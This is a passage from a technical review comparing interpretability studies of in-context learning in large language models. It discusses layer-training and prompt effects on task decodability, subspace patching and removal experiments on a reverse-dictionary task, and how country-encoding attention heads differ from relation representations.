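| | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
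| Better prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise that training the early layers helps more and also makes the tasks easier to decode. But two other comparisons in the table suggest that a model can represent a concept without making full use of it. For parts of speech, the better prompt raised decodability to 0.97, slightly above the level from training the early layers, but accuracy was only half as high as with that training. For binary operations, training the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 percentage points without changing decodability.

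In the second comparison, training the last ten layers couldn't have changed decodability in the middle of the model, where it peaks. Those layers may have learned to make better use of the same representation, but they can also attend to the demonstrations, so they may instead have learned to identify the task again from scratch.

Han and colleagues reply to Mittal and colleagues that the bottleneck brought no benefit because standard transformers learn the task latents anyway, not because the latents are unhelpful. That may well explain why the two versions performed alike, but not why both failed on distant regression queries or why supplying the known prediction function helped so much. The two accounts are compatible, since Han and colleagues accept elsewhere that a model can fail either by not recognising the task or by not having a good method for it.

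### Restoring and removing a shared subspace

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures for causal use. Its main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "a small guitar having four strings" and must answer "ukulele". With 24 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly 88% of the time.

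Xu and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream along which the words keep the same arrangement from the middle layers to nearly the last. They found a subspace with about 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions. Then they spoiled one part of the prompt, replaced only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace with its value from the intact prompt, and measured how much of the loss this repaired:

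recovery = (log P_patched − log P_spoiled) / (log P_intact − log P_spoiled)

where P is the probability of the right word.

| Spoiled part of the prompt | Highest recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 91% | about 40 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 88% | about 40 |
| Description in the query | 98% | about 42 |

Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. Removing the subspace at its most important layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which cuts the probability to about a third. Keeping the subspace and removing everything else left performance almost intact, except in the last layers. The model could partly compensate for the removal, and compensated better with more demonstrations.

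Xu and colleagues also took the difference between two words' activations under one set of demonstrations, converted it to fit another set, and added it to the activations there. The output shifted strongly from the second word to the first. So later layers respond to how the words' activations are arranged relative to each other, and that arrangement carries over between prompts.

All this is good evidence that the model uses what the subspace contains. But in the reverse dictionary task, the subspace represents the ukulele, which is both what the query describes and the answer, so it is neither a task latent nor an intermediate concept. Patching in the subspace from an intact run supplies most of the answer, which makes the 98% recovery less surprising. Four other tasks, including country to capital and landmark to country, showed similar effects, and the same caution applies to them. The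 effects were weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 (3B) random subspaces often did as well as the chosen one.

### Why the findings differ

The studies ask about different kinds of representation and intervene on them in different ways.

| Study | What the representation stands for | Does it depend on the query? | Main causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opiełka and colleagues | A relation, such as "opposite of" | No | Restoring single heads in a prompt without a rule |
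| Mittal and colleagues | The parameters of a rule | No | Replacing the prediction stage |
| Han and colleagues | Which of several similar tasks to do | No | Patching averages, training some layers |
| Xu and colleagues | The word that answers the query | Yes | Restoring or removing a subspace |
| Hong and colleagues | The country of a city or landmark | Yes | Swapping heads between intact prompts |

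Only the last row is about an intermediate concept. A model could represent the task "city to capital" in a form that depends heavily on the prompt's format, as function vectors do, and still look up the country the same way every time.

The country heads in Gemma also passed both kinds of test. Hong and colleagues identified them by their causal effect, then found that their outputs were similar for different places in the same country. So the two properties Opiełka and colleagues distinguish, driving the answer and representing something consistently, do not always belong to different heads.

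However, the geography experiments tested consistency over a narrower range of prompts. The sources varied between cities, universities and landmarks, but every prompt was a plain list of pairs in English. Function vectors also group by relation, but only when the format stays the same. The country heads might likewise become less consistent if the puzzles were rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

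The causal tests also set different standards. Restoring one head in a prompt without a rule tests whether that head alone can bring back a task. The geography swaps leave 20 good demonstrations in place and test whether the heads can change one ingredient of the answer. These swaps are closer to the "salty" test, in which concept vectors worked. If Hong and colleagues had tested the country heads in prompts without demonstrations, they might have found little effect. Even with two demonstrations, those heads partly separated the countries but hardly changed the answer.

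One could apply both of Opiełka and colleagues' rankings to the country instead of the relation. The prompts would ask about the same places in word lists, in French and in multiple-choice questions. One ranking would score each head by how consistently it groups places by country across formats. The other would score it by how well patching in its output from a question about EPFL in a different format makes the model answer Bern. If the same heads ranked highest in both, the model would have an abstract representation of the country and use it.
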